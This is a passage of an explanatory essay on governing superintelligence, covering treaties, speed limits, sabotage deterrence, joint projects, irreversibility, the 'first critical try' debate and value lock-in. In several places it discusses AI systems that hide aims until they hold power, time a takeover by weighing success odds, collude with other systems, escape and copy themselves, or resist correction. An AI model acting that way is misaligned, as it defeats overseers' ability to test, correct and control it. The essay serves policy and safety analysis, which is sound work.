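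The second objection is that there would be no remedy if people trusted the wrong system. The safeguards Bentham's Bulldog proposes rely mostly on testing, which works well against incompetence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is flawed, and a flawed system fails each test one time in ten. After 50 passes, the chance that it is flawed is below 0.1%. But if the flaw is a hidden aim, and the system behaves well until it has power, it passes every test, and the chance stays at 10%. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that alignment has to come first and guesses that people will be able to verify it fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to do so.

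Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds of handover, a distinction that *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adopts. In the first, AI systems make the decisions. In the second, people also depend on AI systems that could betray them. A government could try the first without the second by delegating decisions it could take back. The essay advises against dismantling human institutions during a handover, because AI systems might themselves return power to people.

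One reader replied that this isn't enough, because institutions can formally survive after their staff have lost the skill to use them. People learn to judge difficult work by doing it. If they only review AI's proposals, their comments may sound competent long after they could no longer produce an alternative. A successful handover would make this worse, since no failure would reveal the lost skill and keeping people in training would look like waste. Corrigibility wouldn't solve this, because somebody would still have to know what to correct.

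### Values and predictions

Some of these disagreements are about what will happen, so evidence could in principle settle them, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Question | Type | Opposing positions |
|---|---|---|
| Will competition remove people from most decisions? | Prediction | roon expects strong pressure, while Jedlička expects people's reactions to change the path |
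| Can people confirm that a superintelligence is trustworthy? | Prediction | Bentham's Bulldog expects so, while others doubt that tests can reveal hidden aims |
| Can people build superintelligence and stay in charge? | Prediction | Barak thinks so if progress is slower, while Mowshowitz knows of no stable way |
| Should people govern themselves even if AI would do it better? | Value | Amodei says yes, while Bentham's Bulldog thinks the quality of decisions may matter more |
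| Does humanity have a special claim to run the world? | Value | Ball says yes, while Bentham's Bulldog would give digital minds political rights |

Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz wants AI to govern, but they disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence without AI ending up governing. Amodei and Bentham's Bulldog could agree on every prediction and still disagree, because Amodei would refuse to hand government over to an AI even if he knew it would rule better. The dispute over digital minds is partly factual, because it depends on whether such minds could have welfare.

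According to Axios, some Anthropic staff think people "will and should" hand over authority. This view combines a prediction with a value judgment, and the prediction can make the value judgment look more reasonable than it is. Someone who thinks a handover is certain has little reason to ask whether it would be right, and if enough people in the industry think it is certain, they may stop looking for ways to avoid it.

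## What arrangements could govern superintelligence, and must they come first?

Barak's plan for keeping people in charge needs a cap on the pace of AI progress, which no company can impose on its rivals. Governments might be able to impose one. Researchers and campaigners have proposed arrangements ranging from a worldwide ban to a jointly owned laboratory. For each, it matters who would decide, how other parties could check compliance, and whether the rules would still bind an actor that gained a decisive strategic advantage.

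### A ban by treaty

Miotti argued in Persuasion in 2026 that the United States should ban the development of superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement under which each government polices its own companies. If a country outside the agreement tried to build a superintelligence, members would respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence.

He thinks members could check on one another because advanced AI needs an industry that is hard to hide. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and most of the designs come from Nvidia. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

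Miotti concedes that better algorithms and chips could make such monitoring impossible within a few years. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at a tenth of the computing power that a superintelligence would need today. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers could train the same system under the cap after about two years. A cap a hundred times lower would work for a little over six years, but it would also prohibit many more ordinary AI systems.

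MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, tries to address this problem in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both dangerous research and the size of training runs, with extensive checks because the two countries don't trust each other. Research is much harder to monitor than data centres, since a few people can work out a new algorithm and email it to anyone.

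In a reply also published in Persuasion, a writer with decades of experience in computing disputes the danger itself. Like Müller, the writer objects to ranking machines and people on one scale of intelligence. The writer adds that programs have long written other programs, and that self-improvement, like nearly every other process, reaches an equilibrium. The writer also argues that a ban could deprive people of tools against real threats, such as AI that quickly designs a vaccine for an engineered virus, and prefers government standards, with independent experts who test and approve the most powerful systems.

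The point about intelligence is a problem for any treaty that bans "superintelligence" by name, because inspectors couldn't say when a country had broken it. A cap on computing power avoids this problem. Chalmers's point that improvement could stop far above the human level is an objection to the equilibrium argument. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient, so AI that sped up the design of both equally could still favour the attacker.

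Miotti uses nuclear non-proliferation as his precedent and notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But that system has survived several failures, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs and none came to dominate the world. A ban on superintelligence might not survive even one successful violation.

### Speed limits and embedded auditors

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to slow an intelligence explosion and to use them when evidence of danger emerges, but they do not call for a ban. One option, which they call a speed limit, would restrict how much AI capabilities could grow in a given period. In their central scenario, software efficiency doubles nine times in about 17 months. If the limit allowed at most one doubling every 4.5 months, the recent pace, the same growth would take about 40 months.

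They also propose that governments could:

- make further development conditional on safeguards, such as reliable monitoring of automated research
- work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs
- require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection, so that agents could not repeat the attack on Hugging Face

Governments would need to know what was happening inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want them to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, how companies divide their spending between staff and chips, and who approves wider use of an AI system inside the company. Independent auditors could work inside the leading developers, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

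Any such power could be abused, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except the one it favours. Applying the same published measure of capability to every company would make this harder, but researchers haven't agreed on one. A company close to the limit would also have a reason to test its models less thoroughly, and perhaps only an on-site auditor would notice.

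The speed limit and the auditors depend on each other. Nobody could enforce the limit without auditors, and no human auditor could keep up if a new generation of AI arrived every few days. The arrangement might last for years and then fail quickly if one company got so far past the limit that its auditors could no longer judge what it was doing.

A limit in only one country could also let another take the lead. Suppose American companies keep to today's pace while a rival seven months behind automates its research and moves ten times as fast. The rival would catch up in less than a month.

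Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each country gains by racing, even though both would prefer that neither raced. But Forethought thinks cooperation is possible, because few leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months and might remove them from power. Countries also spy on each other well enough to detect cheating, and if the game repeats, each can punish the other for it.

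This works only if others detect cheating before the cheater has won. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Spies may learn more than regulators, but they would need to learn it within weeks. Forethought considers limits on what each country builds, such as a yearly cap on chips or power stations, easier to enforce because they apply to things people can see. These limits would slow an industrial explosion but do little against an intelligence explosion that ran on existing chips.

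### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that cannot agree might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks on training runs and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

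Each state would decide for itself when to act and use its own spies to check on the others. The main attraction of this arrangement is that it needs no treaty and no trust. It would probably not survive the arrival of superintelligence, because the owner could use the system to defend its data centres, so the threat has to work before then.

Critics doubt that threatening sabotage would work as a deterrent. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas AI progress is gradual and gives no obvious moment to strike. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which only has to punish, sabotage has to stop the project, which is hard if copies of the model are kept elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. To address some of these objections, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states make clear in advance what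 they would do and build data centres away from cities.

Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could tempt rivals to strike first. They advise governments to clarify whether and how they would deter one another, so that nobody escalates by mistake. The advice is sensible, but rivals can also learn from a public red line how far they can safely go.

### A national project

A government could take charge of the work instead of restraining the companies. Forethought thinks heavy investment, better protection against theft, export controls on chips and the recruitment of Chinese researchers might let the United States keep a lead long enough to allow pauses for safety.

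Whoever runs the project must decide whose orders the system follows, and Forethought thinks the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If superintelligent labour then came to make up 99% of the economy, the board would determine what happened to everyone else. It might give power back, but only if it chose to.

A national project would therefore keep control of the system, but the checks on the project might fail once AI replaces officials and soldiers. Forethought prefers a national lead in which several companies share the work, with strong protections against a takeover by people. Development would be slower than if all the companies pooled their chips, which would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training run. Forethought considers the slower pace an advantage during an intelligence explosion.

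### A joint international project

Several countries could build superintelligence together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund jointly and govern through a council where each has one vote. Members of an AI project could check on one another by placing their own engineers on site, which is easier than inspecting a rival's data centres.

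One important weakness of the comparison with CERN is that CERN publishes its results, and knowledge of particle physics gives its director no power over governments. Publishing the weights of a superintelligence would give the system to everybody, including terrorists, while keeping them secret would give the project's managers power that CERN's managers have never had.

Forethought prefers to learn from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. After five years they began to negotiate permanent terms, which came into force four years later. A superintelligence project could not wait that long. In the 17-month scenario, the takeoff would be over before negotiations on permanent terms began.

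Forethought considered a project that included China extremely infeasible in the politics of 2025. But it points out that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war, and that Egypt and Israel became partners in the 1970s after fighting each other several times. A project of the United States and its allies would be easier to arrange, but China would still have a reason to race against it.

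### Bostrom's open investment model

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes relying more on existing institutions. Companies would develop the technology under government rules, with stronger corporate governance, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Foreigners who owned part of the leading company would have less reason to fear its success or to sabotage it. Shareholders would elect the board, host-country regulators would supervise the company, and auditors and courts would do most of the checking on its conduct.

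Bostrom thinks this model could begin sooner than a new international laboratory, which matters if little time remains, but he accepts that it is very imperfect. Wealthier people would have more influence, and people without savings would depend on their governments to invest for them. The model also needs somebody to enforce property rights after superintelligence arrives, because a chief executive who could ignore a court and her own board, as in the example of perfect control without governance, could also ignore a shareholder in Brazil.

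### Which problems can wait for better AI?

All these proposals are difficult, and there is an argument for postponing the problem. A misaligned superintelligence would take over, making the other questions irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to design better institutions than they could design themselves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI may soon find much faster, and they think technologies that will arrive late, such as nanotechnology, need only a few experts now.

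Other problems arise before superintelligence can help solve them. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and a later superintelligence would obey that group. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than an AI takeover, because an AI system can seize power more easily with the help of people who are already powerful.

Some later problems can only be solved early. Governments are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build in ten years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and even superintelligent advisers might not shorten that by much. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in charge when a takeoff starts will probably still be in charge when it ends.

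AI researchers also have influence that they will lose once AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross agreed lines. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research through international coordination. This is the kind of pressure MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind, and Anthropic's figures imply that it will be effective only for a limited time.

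Because each step may look modest, they also want society to agree in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's measure of automated research is not the same, but it had reached 26% by August 2026, so if governments had not agreed on a trigger by then, it could easily come too late.

The drawback of acting early is that people writing rules now know little about what those rules will govern. Forethought therefore recommends that major new laws expire unless legislators renew them. Governments can also leave some problems for later, such as the details of a future economy, but inspectors, tested verification methods and a balance of power must be in place before they are needed.

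### A deal to share the winnings

An agreement between rivals is the clearest case of an arrangement that must come before superintelligence. Suppose two countries are racing to build it, the winner will take everything, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Suppose also that each country values a share of the world's power and resources at the square root of that share. Half the world is then worth 0.71 rather than 0.5, because each increase in a country's share adds less value than the one before.

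For the country that is behind, a guaranteed 20% share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. The guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much, and the leader also gains from the bargain.

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the race | 80% | 20% |
| Value of racing | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Value of a certain share equal to that chance | 0.89 | 0.45 |
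| Smallest certain share that is as good as racing | 64% | 4% |

Any split that gives the rival between 4% and 36% is better for both sides than a race. The square root is only an illustration, and a rather cautious one, since MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people are usually more averse to risk than it implies. Under the usual economic formula, with the degree of risk aversion that US cost-benefit guidelines assume, no prize could make up for even a small risk of ending with nothing.

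Real leaders may not think like this. Someone who wants supremacy for its own sake might value 20% of the world at a fifth of the whole, so the deal would gain them only the avoided costs of the race. Overconfidence is another obstacle. If both countries think they have an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64% of the world, which adds up to at least 128%.

The larger difficulty is that, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, the incentive to share disappears once one side has superintelligence. The other side knows this in advance, so it has little reason to slow down in return for a promise to share.

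Something other than the winner's goodwill would have to hold the winner to the deal, and there are several candidates, none of them complete:

- **The AI itself.** Developers could train the system to respect the agreement and refuse orders to break it. This would bind the winner even after victory, but the rival would have to verify the training, and nobody can yet reliably detect a hidden loyalty.
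- **Chips.** Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the supply chain, and chip factories take a long time to build. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. It would fade as the winner learned to make everything itself.
- **Payment in advance.** The leader could give its rival something that it could not easily take back, such as data centres on the rival's own territory. The rival would then not have to rely on a promise, but it would also have more means to race.

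AI might also help countries reach an agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that exchange their governments' secrets, agree on terms and then forget everything except the deal. This would remove a common reason negotiations fail, but each side would still have to trust the other's negotiator and keep its word.

### What exists in December 2026

In the United States, the main new arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six companies signed on 29 September. The name is misleading because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term that way too (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

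The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by 31 December and minimum standards by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies would choose their own auditors, whereas Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring independent ones.

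The federal government has other powers, such as the export controls it applied to Claude Fable 5. Miotti writes that these forced Anthropic to disable both Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. These powers can stop a sale or punish a company for misleading its customers, but they were not meant to control research that stays inside a laboratory.

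In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the subject "SI", while China's State Council calls it "AI". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

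An outsider could hardly check that commitment, because from abroad an officer who considers each strike looks the same as one who approves everything the computer proposes. Trump also told other leaders in Shenzhen that day that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). As a modest next step, IFP suggests that the two countries use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

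The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Under it, the European Commission can demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models and have them withdrawn from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the Act applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, so it gives the Commission much less influence over a system that an American developer keeps for its own research.

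Chan and colleagues find the same gap in a wider set of reporting rules, including those of California, New York and the EU. They conclude that the rules either inadequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. None of these laws and agreements limits how fast capabilities may grow, gives the United States and China a way to verify each other's research, or commits the winner of a race to share anything. They also do not settle who could give orders to a superintelligence that a company built and used only internally.

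## Which effects of its arrival could not be reversed?

Since no agreement in force limits how fast AI may improve, people might have to correct mistakes after a superintelligence had arrived. Writers who call its arrival irreversible may mean any of three things:

1. People could not withdraw the technology, because somebody could always copy it or build it again.
2. People could not regain control once they had lost it.
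3. People could not change the direction of history, because some regime or set of values had become permanent.

One of these can be true without the others. Nobody could withdraw gunpowder from the world today, but people still decide when guns fire. A dictator might use a superintelligence that obeyed every order to make a regime permanent, which would fix the direction of history without anyone losing control of the machine.

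### Withdrawing the technology

Knowledge of how to build a superintelligence would be the hardest thing to withdraw. A ban could stop researchers from using it but couldn't make them forget it. A trained model's weights would be nearly as hard to eliminate because they are easy to copy. If 500 copies existed and inspectors had an independent 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, the chance that they would delete them all would be less than 1%.

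Hardware is easier to restrict than model weights, which can't run without chips and electricity. Few factories can make the most advanced chips. If governments closed those factories and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone in under seven years. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a shortage that prevented anyone from training a new superintelligence might still leave enough machines to run a stolen one. Better algorithms would also make up for lost chips, just as they would weaken a cap on training runs.

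A lasting withdrawal would therefore have to cover research as well as machines. Yudkowsky and Soares call for such a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay on the dispute over the book, compares the halt to the way countries have so far prevented nuclear war.

Nuclear weapons show that governments can restrict a technology even after knowledge of how to build it has spread. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design within about three years. The main obstacle for most countries is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. Since the mid-1980s the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000, and South Africa dismantled all six of its bombs around 1990.

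Governments went further with chemical weapons. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. But some members cheated. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force kept using chemical weapons.

Withdrawal in these cases was partial, and it would probably be harder with superintelligence. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objects that the great powers limited weapons they already had, whereas a halt would require them never to acquire the most impressive systems. This objection applies to a ban in advance, and the comparison would be closer once superintelligence existed. Even then, a single successful violation might be enough to defeat the ban, whereas Syria's violation did not defeat the ban on chemical weapons. Armies also gave up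 poison gas partly because it was of little use against troops with masks, and few governments would think a superintelligence of little use.

Economic dependence would make AI even more costly to give up. Farms and hospitals might come to need it, as they have never needed warheads. Suppose AI and robots double an economy's output every year, as in Binder's basic case, and output falls back to its starting level without them. Switching them off after one year would cut output by half, after two years by three-quarters, and after five years by 97%. In the Great Depression, American output fell by a little over a quarter. The real loss could be larger, because many of the people who used to do the work would have lost the skills for it.

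Countries sometimes abandon a technology they rely on. Germany got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear reactors in 2000 and closed the last of them in 2023. But the phase-out took more than two decades, and other sources of power replaced the reactors. A government that wanted to switch off a dangerous AI system might have only days to do it.

### The argument that people would get only one attempt

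According to the claim about lost control, people could not switch off a superintelligence even if they accepted the consequences. Bostrom compares people to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He argues that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. "We may only ever get one shot at this," he says in an article from the Oxford Martin School.

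Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book. They divide the development of AI at the point where it becomes able to kill everyone or to resist attempts to align it. Before that point, people can learn from a failed test. After it, a failure might leave nobody alive to learn. Their conclusion, that alignment must succeed on the first attempt at the critical level, needs three premises:

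1. The situation in which an AI system could take over differs in important ways from any in which people can safely test one.
2. A system in that situation could resist correction.
3. If it did, people would have no second chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about testing with an analogy in which a co-worker, Bob, is considered for dictator of a country and first tried out as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Once he commands an army, he has options he lacked in the trial. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge how his daughters would use power before they had any. Developers could try to trick an AI system into believing it could take over, but they would then be testing a system weak enough to fall for the trick.

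*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates the other two premises with Viking 1, an American spacecraft on Mars. Nobody could go and repair it, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The error had cut off the radio link they needed to correct it, and a superintelligence that resisted its operators might deliberately cut off their means of correcting it.

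One contributor to the online discussion of Yudkowsky's post defines a critical try as one that is likely to prevent any further tries. An asteroid heading for Earth instead sets a deadline. If people saw it early enough, they could send a second mission after the first one missed.

The three premises don't show that the attempt would probably fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after learning enough from safer missions. The argument is alarming only if people can't learn enough about AI in the same way.

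Yudkowsky thinks researchers can't align a superintelligence on the first attempt, and he cites the loss of Mars Observer as evidence. Its engineers understood the relevant physics, had the experience of earlier missions and could test the equipment on Earth. In 1993 NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, built up during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Researchers understand AI models much less well than those engineers understood their spacecraft. This is a good reason to expect surprises, though a few selected failures can't show how often first attempts fail. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky still thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

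A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Most replies to the argument concern the third question.

### Gradual arrival

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak, who wants AI to monitor AI, calls the book's sharp division between before and after "binary" and says reality is much more continuous. A contributor to the discussion of his essay extends the story of Bob to make the same point. AI systems would do an intern's work, then a junior employee's and then a manager's, and perhaps run a town and a province before anyone gave them a country. Their hacking skill would similarly pass that of a top expert, a top team and finally the most capable state, with time between each step. On this view, the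 decisive situation would not differ greatly from ones people had already tested, and researchers could see along the way which methods were starting to fail.

Yudkowsky answers that a continuous process can still be too fast to learn from. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border, but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. It expected a German army to take at least three days to get through, and probably a week, which would give French troops time to arrive. In 1940 the Germans came through quickly, and although they came one battalion after another, France could not rebuild its defences between battalions. A commenter on the post explains this in terms of control engineering, where a system fails when it goes off course faster than its controller can bring it back.

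A system's behaviour could also change suddenly while its abilities improved smoothly. Suppose a misaligned system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued obedience at 10. It will attempt a takeover once its chance of success is above 10%. If that chance rises from 8% to 9% to 11% over three generations, the first two will obey and the third will attempt a takeover.

This example also partly supports Barak, because an attempt with an 11% chance of success would probably fail and so warn people. A system that expected its developers to replace it soon would have little to lose by trying early. But if it valued continued obedience at 95, it would wait until its chance of success was above 95%, and the first visible sign would probably come too late. Gradual progress therefore protects much better against impatient systems than against patient ones.

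### Learning from smaller failures

Others accept that there will be a critical attempt but think people will be well prepared for it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) says Yudkowsky slides from claiming that people must succeed on the first critical try to claiming that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Christiano accepts only the first claim, since he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, including small models of alignment failure. Carlsmith adds that people might catch AI systems trying to take over and learn from that. People who reply this way also dispute the premise about testing, because they think safe cases resemble the dangerous one in the ways that matter.

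Yudkowsky replies that he never said people could learn nothing. He questions whether they can learn enough, and notes that experience can also mislead. France built the Maginot Line on lessons from the First World War, in which it would have been very effective. Critics in the discussion of his post accept that the disagreement is about how much carries over from safe tests, and they rightly note that historical analogies can't show how much will carry over for AI.

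Companies may also fix only the failures they can see. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, 10 of which no test can detect, and each round of testing removes half of the detectable ones. After five rounds, the number of detectable flaws has fallen by 97%, from 90 to about three, but the 10 undetectable flaws remain and make up nearly four in five of those left.

Learning a lesson may not change what people do. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post writes that at least two people had described, in classified reports, how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode under the conditions in which Chernobyl's later did. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive, so they prohibited operators from letting the reactor approach those conditions. But the control system did not display a figure that operators needed to comply.

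The contributor who extended the story of Bob similarly concedes that people might explain away a series of growing failures and end up in a very bad place, having "had many shots and missed them all". The idea that there is only one attempt would then be wrong, but the outcome would be no better.

### Systems that hold one another back

A superintelligence might be unable to resist correction if other systems of similar ability opposed it. Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* recommends several imperfect layers of defence instead of a single solution, and one layer could be AI systems that monitor one another.

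Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a scheme would itself have to work the first time. If nobody knows how to make any of the systems care about people, he adds, the systems could gain more by bargaining with one another than by protecting humanity. Carlsmith is more hopeful but sees the same difficulty. If people need systems B, C and D to restrain system A, all four together may be able to take over. He separates the ways in which this could go wrong:

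| How people lose control | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One system takes over alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems cooperate to take over | Blocking private communication between them, and relying less on AI agents for defence |
| Many systems seek power at about the same time without cooperating | Avoiding shocks, such as a war, that would tempt them all at once |
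| Many systems seek power separately over a long period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid giving one system the power to take over alone. Takeovers by several systems are harder to prevent, because systems might join a rebellion that another had started, even if they had no earlier agreement to do so.

The value of having AI systems police each other depends heavily on whether they would fail together. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 1 in 100,000. If the same company trained them all with a method that has a 10% chance of failing on all five at once, it is 1 in 10.

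### Partial loss of control

People may also lose control of some systems for a while without losing everything, as happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If failures at a dangerous level of ability were like this, people would get a second chance, contrary to the third premise.

Whether they could use it depends partly on how much time they have. Carlsmith describes one system that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, followed by an unrelated escape in another country. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained full control before the second. If events moved ten times as fast, they would have 18 days to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares rapid technological change to a world in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

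Yudkowsky answers that being able to imagine a mild failure does not rule out a fatal one. Small losses can also accumulate if people never fully reverse them. If people permanently lost 2% of the computing power they still controlled in each incident, they would have lost more than half of their original computing power after 35 incidents.

Such losses are more likely to last because it would be difficult to delete every copy of the AI. *The Problem* quotes an older standard from Anthropic, which associated one of its highest risk levels with AI that could replicate, gather resources and avoid "being shut down in the real world indefinitely". Even if people still ran every government, they could not get rid of such a system, though they might contain it as they contain computer viruses.

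### Extinction

A superintelligence that took over might leave people alive. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they agree less about whether this would lead to extinction. Extinction would be permanent, whereas survivors could still regain power if the system broke down, if other systems defeated it, or if it gave power back, however unlikely each of these might be.

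Extinction could also happen without any loss of control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would provide, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create. Someone with a perfectly obedient system could ask it to design a virus that killed everyone. Solving alignment on the first attempt would not prevent this, nor would a working off switch if the person who controlled it wanted the virus.

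Amadori and colleagues describe camps that disagree about how likely extinction is, but nobody on either side argues that humanity could recover from it.

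## Could a regime or a set of values be fixed for good?

Extinction would be permanent because nobody would be left to reverse it. A regime could also become permanent while people were still alive and wanted to change it. No past regime has managed this, but *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022; also published by Forethought, 2023) argues that AGI could make it possible. The paper concludes that an institution run by AI could pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It assumes AI that does every task as well and as cheaply as any person, so the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

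This claim is mainly about whether such an institution is feasible. Finnveden and his co-authors only briefly discuss whether anyone would want one or gain enough power to set one up.

Finnveden and his co-authors say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run future falls sharply. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* instead uses the term for features that are almost impossible to change. The two definitions can give different answers about a dictator who could change his laws any day but never will. Finnveden and his co-authors would call the laws locked in, because a well-informed observer could predict that they will stay, but under Ord's definition it is unclear whether they are. Writers also differ about how long lock-in has to last. *Here Are The Pathways*, an online survey of routes to lock-in, counts anything that lasts for centuries.

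### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. People can store a goal exactly, however complex it is.
2. They can build AI systems that pursue this goal faithfully.
3. The systems stay faithful as they learn and as the world changes.
4. A dominant power can protect the institution from accidents and opponents.

Writing preserves too little of what people think to satisfy the first premise. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about gene editing, and they didn't record enough to make their answer clear. A stored mind could answer new questions, whether it was a detailed digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had spent years discussing borderline cases with the institution's founders.

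Stored data can become corrupted, but keeping copies solves this problem. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping before the next check, when the system resets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. An earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep others around the world. Finnveden accepts that storing 25 bits in place of every one would be a heavy burden for all data, but it would need little extra storage for a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers.

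The second premise requires a solution to alignment, which nobody has yet. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of it. The systems need not be smarter than people. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, which would let it run very slow and expensive checks on its own systems. The systems' values could also differ slightly from their makers'. An AI built to stop anyone using weapons of mass destruction could judge a few odd cases differently from its makers and still do its job.

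The easier version is available only to an institution that is already dominant. A country that had just won a race to superintelligence would have built its systems in a hurry, and it would have to rely on them while it developed more trustworthy ones. If alignment failed, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling, and its rule could be permanent.

Drift is harder to rule out, because copying protects stored data but doesn't stop a system's goals from changing as it learns. Suppose an AI system must preserve democracy, and one voter makes a billion digital copies of himself. The system has to decide whether each copy gets a vote, and a series of such decisions could take it far from what its founders intended.

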